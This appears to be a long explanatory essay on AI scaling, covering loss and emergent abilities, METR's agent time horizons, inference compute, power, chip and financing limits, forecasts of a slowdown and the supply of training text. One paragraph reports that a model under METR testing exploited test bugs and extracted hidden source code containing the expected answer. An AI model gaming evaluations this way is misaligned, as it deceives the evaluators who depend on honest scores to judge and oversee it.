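
### Why loss does not reveal abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens are unrelated to any given ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learned arithmetic and its loss on each of these tokens fell by 3, its average loss would fall by only 0.0003, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

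An ability can seem to appear suddenly even though accuracy on each token rises smoothly. If an answer is 20 tokens long and every token must be correct, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time produces a correct answer 1% of the time. This rises to 36% when accuracy per token is 95%, and to 82% when it is 99%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that many apparent jumps become gradual when researchers give partial credit.

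In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) presents this dispute as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The believer points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The sceptic answers that language models already beat people at predicting the next token, so a lower loss need not mean progress towards general ability. The sceptic has a point about loss as a measure, since a system can predict the next word of a tax guide better than a person can and still be unable to prepare a tax return.

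Patel's sceptic also cites an estimate that an AI would need 10³⁵ FLOP to write a scientific paper. Patel defines this as the compute for a manuscript *indistinguishable* from a human one, but a paper can be correct and useful without meeting that standard. Such figures reflect how excess loss adds up along a text. An ideal judge who knew both probability distributions exactly would gain 0.25 units of evidence per token when distinguishing human writing from the output of a model with Chinchilla's excess. After 20 tokens of human writing, that typically amounts to odds of about 150 to 1 that a person wrote it. For a text ten times as long to be equally hard to distinguish, the excess must fall to a tenth, which takes about 400,000 times the compute by the re-estimate and 3 million times by the 2022 values.

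### How errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly small errors can add up over a series of actions. A learner watches an expert and copies what the expert does. In situations that the expert gets into, it errs with probability *ε* at each step. But its first mistake may put it in a situation that the expert never reached, where it has no examples to follow. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. For a task of *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps can be as high as about

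*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) ≈ *εT*²/2

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 10-step task has about 0.05 wrong steps on average, but a 100-step task can have about 5. If the learner could recover immediately from each mistake, the 100-step task would have only 0.1.

A system that learned from Anna's finished returns might face this problem. If it enters a wrong figure on the first page, the rest of the return builds on a mistake that none of her returns contains. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the learner act and having the expert show what to do in the situations that result. Errors then grow only in proportion to *T*, provided that the expert can recover from them. Reinforcement learning helps in a similar way, because the model practises on the consequences of its own actions. The quadratic growth is therefore at most a limit of the training method.

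Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that even when a system learns only from recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs can be independent of the task's length. Their analysis measures error by the logarithmic loss that language models use, applied to the whole sequence of actions. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, which can offset the extra chances to go wrong. The result requires that the total score for the task stays within a fixed range and that the expert follows a rule that does not grow more complex with the number of steps. Long returns are therefore no harder to learn than short ones if Anna uses the same procedure on every page, but they are harder if each page needs its own procedure.

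### A half-life for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, for example by writing and running code. The research organisation METR estimates an agent's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, running the agent on the same tasks, and fitting a curve of its success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

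The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If a task consists of many small steps and failing any of them ruins the whole, success falls off like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. An agent with 50% horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

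*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, does not fit a constant failure rate. METR first measured its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes. This result alone is weak evidence, because METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the low end implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. But earlier models' 80% horizons were also shorter than a constant failure rate implies. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons,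 rather than about three times shorter.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the failure rate is probably not constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ) and *λ* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of *k* of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the two curves differ most at high reliability.

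| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |

METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows these high-reliability horizons, although much useful work depends on them.

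A falling curve of this shape can arise even if agents do not become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have one of 8 hours, with a constant failure rate in each. As the time a human needs for a task rises from zero to one hour, average success falls by 42%. From four hours to five, it falls by only 9%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier kind of task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot be used to distinguish this effect from a real decline in the failure rate during a task, and that even a rising rate could produce them. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's data, they give no evidence of a decline for any model, and for some leading models they suggest a rising rate. Zhao stresses that this result depends on assumptions that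 cannot be verified from the data. The preprint has a single author, who used AI tools for much of the mathematics.

### What time horizons measure

METR's original paper found that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR remeasured Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on a larger set of tasks. In March it corrected a statistical error, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites METR's figures of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

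METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it well. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

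*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is a figure from an expert instead of a valid measurement from the people METR recruited.

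Cheating has become a problem too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Some of the gap arises because experts in a field can work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so the same task counts as shorter, but Naam argues that this doesn't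 explain the whole gap.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), partly addresses these criticisms. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

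### Buying accuracy when the model is used

Developers can also use more compute at inference, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers or make several attempts. OpenAI measured the effect for its o1 model in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), using problems from a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad.

| Attempts per problem | How the system chose its answer | Correct |
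|---|---|---|
| 1 | No choice needed | 74% |
| 64 | The most common answer | 83% |
| 1,000 | A trained scoring program | 93% |

Using 64 times the compute removed about a third of the errors, and using 1,000 times the original amount removed nearly three-quarters, though some of that larger gain came from a better method of choosing among answers.

Extra attempts help most when a system fails at random and can recognise success. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one success 89% of the time. Extra attempts don't help on tasks the system always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so more attempts could improve its results only on the rest.

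Ord objects in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a developer pays for training once but for extra inference at every use. If training costs $100 million and the model does a billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to each. If one attempt costs 50 cents, making 64 attempts costs $32 per task. The objection is weaker when a developer can train the next model on the last one's best answers, so that it reaches them in fewer attempts. Ord also discusses this possibility, which replaces a recurring expense with a one-off one but works only where someone can tell which answers are best.

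### Exponential costs and software progress

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Sceptics argue from the same relationship that progress must stall, since each equal step forward takes several times the resources of the one before. The scaling law supports them on loss. Halving the loss takes about 50 times the compute, so halving it three times takes about 125,000 times as much.

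Better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, software improvements alone would increase effective compute 50-fold, enough to halve excess loss, in a little under four years. A growing supply of chips would shorten that time.

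Past software gains may be a poor guide, however, because much of the improvement came from changes that developers can make only once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examined an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over the same period and could account for a gain of about 7,000-fold. Most of that gain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so developers of small models gained far less. Another saving came from dividing compute between model size and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, instead of by a 2020 rule that favoured larger models.

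But agents have improved much faster than the scaling law for loss would suggest. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Three years later, Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, a gain of about eight doublings. In Ord's original model, each doubling requires halving the failure rate. If that took as much compute as halving the excess loss, eight doublings would have needed more than 10¹³ times the effective compute, which is more than chips and software can have supplied in three years. Developers must have found ways to reduce failures that take less compute than predicting text more accurately, most likely reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The growing amount of compute needed to lower loss therefore does not determine how fast AI improves at such tasks, though it may still matter for judgment and other work where success is hard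 to check.

AI systems may now be speeding up software progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

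## How much computing can be built, and how fast

Developers have improved AI models partly by training each generation with more computation, so progress depends on how many chips they can buy, power and connect. The standard way to project this comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), which estimated the largest training run that each scarce input would allow by 2030 and took the smallest result as the ceiling. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and were growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would make them about 4,000 (4⁶) times as large, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

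### What power and chip production allow

The size of a training run is

number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 performs up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's total for the run implies that the chips averaged about 40% of this:

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

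Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI estimated that it would need only about 6 gigawatts. It assumed that chips would become four times as efficient by 2030, that 8-bit arithmetic would double their efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.

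To find out whether one developer could get 6 gigawatts, Epoch AI started from the roughly 40 gigawatts that US data centres could draw in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest developer controlled a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to a single training run, that run would have 8 gigawatts, spread over several sites. The growth rates are uncertain, so the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

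A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is estimated to need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent in newer chips. In 2024, the main limits on production were packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed the processor data. Epoch AI expected output to grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its median projection, one developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030, five times as many as that run would need.

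### Communication delays

Even with unlimited chips and power, a training run cannot finish arbitrarily fast. A model learns from text in batches and has to update its parameters after each batch before starting the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers one after another, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out the corrections. Extra chips can share the work on a layer, but they can't start until the previous layer is finished. They also have to exchange results, so each layer takes at least about 120 microseconds per batch.

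Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 700 trillion parameters in nine months.

1. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens of text.
2. In batches of 60 million tokens, that makes about 230 million batches.
3. Nine months contain 24 million seconds, so each batch has about a tenth of a second.
4. At 120 microseconds per layer, that is enough time for about 850 layers.

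Larger models usually have more layers, so they need more time for each batch as well as more batches. Epoch AI calculated that the largest model that could be trained in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Very large runs also need chips in different servers to work on the same layer, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

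The distance between data centres limits training less than the volume of data they must exchange. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel through 11,000 kilometres of optical fibre, enough to link data centres across the United States. If each update needs two trips around such a loop, 300 days allow about 240 million updates, and the ceiling is again around 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single 2024 network switch would take almost five seconds each time, which would limit runs to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can raise that limit by installing more switches and fibre.

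| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips (equivalent to 20 to 400 million H100s) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI estimated that power sets the lowest ceiling on the size of training runs and chips the next lowest, and it considered its ceiling for training data the most uncertain. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), which Epoch AI published three months later, estimates that moving data would hold back runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of that size, although much larger batches might get around the problem.

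The supply of power and chips limits computing, but companies can expand both. The speed of light sets a fixed limit on how fast chips can exchange results, which puts a ceiling on training. That ceiling depends on the training method, and a method that needed fewer updates or fewer layers would raise it.

### The forecast against events

Data centres have grown faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024, when it thought sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, could already supply its computers with 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. These estimates come largely from satellite images and permits, and about 80% of such estimates are within a factor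 of 1.4 of the true value.

Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity. In June, Epoch AI expected it to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. That many H100s, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, roughly eight times the compute used to train Grok 4.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by May 2028, but current construction suggests slower growth. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have only about 2.3 gigawatts by then. A larger project could still overtake it, since builders have turned empty land into working data centres in under two years.

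Electricity grids expand much more slowly. In Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a new transmission line took about ten years, connecting a power plant to the US grid took five on average, and delivery of a transformer could take two. A company that wants a data centre in two years must therefore find a site with spare capacity or generate its own electricity. Both become harder as sites grow. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. No existing industrial site uses that much, so developers might have to spread training over several locations.

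The supply of chips looks sufficient so far. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the world would need the equivalent of about 100 million H100s for one developer to obtain the 20 million required for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Getting from 15 million to 100 million by the end of 2030 would require growth of 46% a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts current growth much higher, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

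The supply of memory could slow the growth of computing capacity. The bank Jefferies found that tight supply had given the three remaining makers of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, unprecedented power over prices (reported in New Kerala, *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*, 2026). Much of the growth in high-bandwidth memory in 2024 came from factories that had previously made ordinary DRAM. Manufacturers cannot keep converting factories indefinitely, so further growth will depend more on building new ones.

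It is harder to tell whether training runs are still on trend, because developers rarely publish the size of their runs. The largest run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs grew about threefold a year from that date, that would be enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

### Why money may run out first

Power plants would add little to the cost of a large training run. An H100 costs about $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needs, while Epoch AI estimated that a gas power plant costs about $900 per kilowatt of capacity, or $2,500 with carbon capture. A developer that paid for all its own power plants and fuel would spend about 20% more than it would on the chips alone.

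Complete data centres are far more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. S&P Global (2026) puts capital costs at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, and The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion. At these prices, the 6 gigawatts of data centres needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost between $150 billion and $300 billion. They would need only half a percent of US generating capacity.

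Five companies, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* reports that their capital spending has grown about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown about 23%. By the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), they were spending more than their operations brought in. At Amazon, the cash left over after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). The five companies are turning to loans, share sales and leases to cover the difference, according to FactSet (2026). Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares.

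The companies are still very profitable, and investors have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

This growth would be hard to sustain for many years. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If that spending kept growing by 70% a year, it would exceed $14 trillion in 2031, nearly a quarter of the roughly $60 trillion the world pays its workers each year. Investors would be unlikely to provide that much unless AI were already doing a large share of the world's paid work. Physical limits on energy and chip efficiency would still be several orders of magnitude away.

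### Forecasts of a slowdown

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so scaling that took about six years after the release of ChatGPT would take 20 to 25. If budgets stopped growing, the slowdown would be about this large, because computing power would grow only as chips became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so quadrupling training compute would take four years instead of one. *Slowdown After 2028* also assumes that developers will run out of natural text at around the same time, and that training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already have.

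In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This is consistent with his earlier argument about the recurring cost of inference.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a three-part model to work out how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons.

1. An agent's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is the number of operations and *A* measures how efficiently the software uses them.
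2. Software improves through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement may make the next one harder to find. If compute for experiments grows at a steady exponential rate, *A* eventually grows at a fixed multiple of that rate.
3. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025.

It follows that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its exponential growth rate would halve, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

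Whitfill and colleagues tested one consequence of the model on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, roughly as predicted, though the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. They do not consider this result decisive. Most of the time horizons were also estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured directly.

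In the model, if OpenAI's spending follows the company's own projection, with growth slowing from about 2028, an agent with a 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than if the trend continued. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

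Developments since then have cast doubt on the strict proportion between the two growth rates. Time horizons now double about every four months, but growth in AI computing capacity has not sped up to match. If horizons kept doubling at that pace from the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, they would reach a working month of about 167 hours by mid-2027. Compute is also the only constraint on software research in the model, so software could improve faster than the model predicts if AI systems take over much of the researchers' work. On the other hand, the model depends on chips continuing to get cheaper at the past rate, and Dettmers says they won't.

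### Dettmers's case that scaling is nearly over

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025, Dettmers estimated that scaling had one year left, or perhaps two. He is an expert on running AI models with fewer bits per number. He does not doubt that AI is useful, and a month later he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. But he disputes the idea that AI can keep improving until it does everything people do.

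Dettmers starts with the movement of data. A useful computation has to bring information together from different places and then combine it. Smaller transistors have made combining information much more efficient, but moving it has improved much less. Processors, for example, keep data in several caches made with the same technology, and the larger caches are slower because their contents are further away. Most of the area of a modern chip now goes to memory. Engineers could easily build a chip with enormous arithmetic power, he writes, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He thinks the transformer's balance between local computation and data movement is already close to the physical optimum, so better designs can gain little.

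The next step concerns chips. Dettmers says that graphics chips stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have relied on features they could add only once:

- arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, and later on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers
- circuits designed to multiply matrices, the large tables of numbers that neural networks use
- high-bandwidth memory
- dedicated hardware for moving blocks of data

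He thinks 4-bit numbers are the last item on the list, because using fewer bits would either save memory but reduce speed, or increase speed but take more memory. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack would help a little longer, until 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers concludes that further scaling will soon be physically infeasible. Because of diminishing returns, steady progress in AI has always needed exponentially more computation, but for years chips improved exponentially too, so costs rose only modestly. Once chips stop improving, costs have to rise exponentially.

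He argues that expensive data centres become a liability if clever research improves models more than scaling does. Small Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI already come close to the best models with far fewer resources, and better free software could let anyone run such models cheaply. He therefore expects countries that put AI to use throughout the economy, as he thinks China does, to gain more than those racing to build superintelligence. He also rejects the idea that a superintelligence could improve itself without limit, because it too would need exponentially growing resources. He argues that true AGI would have to do physical work, for which training data are very expensive to collect.

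The claim about chips is too strong. By the prices and speeds given earlier, a V100 from 2017 performed about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar on 16-bit numbers, and an H100 performs about 3 × 10¹⁰. This threefold gain is slow progress for five years, but it required no reduction in precision. The word "physically" is also misplaced, because Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves conventional chips room to become about 100 times more energy-efficient. Rising costs would make scaling unaffordable at some point, but that limit depends on economic conditions.

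### Fu's reply and the evidence since

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers within days, in a reply summarised in Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025). Leading training runs often use about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. Fu argues that better software and training on 4-bit numbers could make use of much of the unused capacity. He adds that existing models were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effects of clusters with over 100,000 of the latest chips.

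The low utilisation partly supports Dettmers, since chips often stand idle waiting for data. Fu answers that programmers can arrange the work so that chips wait less. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 achieved about 40%, so 20% can be improved on. But this is another gain that developers can make only once. Even perfect utilisation would multiply training compute by five, which is little more than a year of growth at the recent rate.

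Hardware figures from 2026 support Fu's view so far. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months and its power use every ten months, so computation per watt at the record sites has risen by about 40% a year. In 2024, Epoch AI had assumed 28% a year for chips. Its *AI scaling* also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much work, which is consistent with faster memory or better software reducing the time chips spend waiting. Google's AI chips have improved too. Broadcom, which helps make them, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of those shipments doubled. Nvidia has only recently begun shipping its next generation of chips,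 Rubin, so it is too early to judge what they add in practice.

AI capabilities have not levelled off either. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Its units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores matter.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
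| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the trend since September 2024 was about 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose at about 16 points a year. Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau, but the index shows no sign of one. We can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, which Dettmers expected to matter more. The two years he allowed for scaling end in December 2027, so his prediction could still come true.

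## How much human data exists, and how closely models trained on it match people

Language models learn mostly from text that people have put on the web, and the supply of that text grows much more slowly than data centre capacity. If the text ran out, more chips would help less, because a larger model cannot remove the error that the scaling formula attributes to too little text. Text also leaves out much of what people do, which may limit how closely a model trained on it can match them, however much text there is.

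### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the usual estimate of the supply of human data in *Will we run out of data?*. They revised it in 2024, with the following steps.

1. Google's index contains roughly 250 billion web pages.
2. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. That makes 1,750 tokens a page, or about 440 trillion in all. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the median at 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
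3. Much of this text is poor. Experiments with filtering suggest that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models much worse.
4. A model can learn from the same text more than once, though it gains less each time. Repetition makes the text worth three to five times its length.

Middle values of 20% and four for the last two steps give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens (510 trillion × 0.2 × 4). The largest training sets of 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues gave a median date of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032.

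The original 2022 version predicted that high-quality text, such as books and news, would run out before 2026. The predicted date has since moved later, partly because other researchers found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages can outperform those trained on hand-picked collections.

The compute used in known training runs roughly indicates how much text developers use now. At 20 tokens per parameter, the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 would correspond to about 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. If training compute triples each year, the text needed grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year and reaches the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens in 2029. At 200 tokens per parameter, it reaches that amount in 2027. Reinforcement learning uses compute without using up web text, so doing more of it would delay these dates. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP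 that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, twice the effective stock.

Other data could extend the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images amount to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. They also cite *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which found that repeating text and adding computer code can make up for losing as much as three-quarters of the text. The whole web, including pages that search engines do not index, has about 3,100 trillion tokens, but much of that is behind logins.

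The limit set by the stock of human text can change, because people keep writing. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, or 80 to 220 words a day for each of five billion internet users. But old pages disappear, and the researchers expect the indexed web to grow by no more than 10% a year.

### Why children need so much less

Children learn language from a tiny fraction of this text. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates that they receive between 100,000 and a million words a month. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) collects estimates for the first five years, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure for age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026)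 gives one for students.

| Learner | Words heard or read |
|---|---|
| Child by age three | At most 30 to 40 million |
| Child by age five | 6 to 60 million |
| Child by age 13 | About 100 million (50 to 200 million) |
| Student of college age | About 350 million |
| Llama 3, 8-billion-parameter version | About 12 trillion |

Llama 3 therefore saw about 34,000 times as many words as a student. But it also learned facts about chemistry, law and thousands of other subjects, so grammar alone is a fairer comparison. *Reading Without a Reader* tested small models throughout training on whether they gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. After 300 billion tokens, one model had risen from chance to 74%, and a larger one reached 80.5%. Reaching those scores took more than 2,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered.

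Frank looked at how vocabulary grows with input. If every word took the same number of hearings to learn, doubling the input would always produce the same progress. Children progress faster than this as they get older because they learn more from each additional word they hear. Language models show no such acceleration, and Frank offers this difference as one possible explanation for the gap in data between children and models.

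Comparing word counts somewhat overstates how efficiently children learn language. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, adults answer them and adjust their speech, and evolution has prepared them to learn. Still, they learn from 100 million words, so the need for trillions is at most a limit of current training methods.

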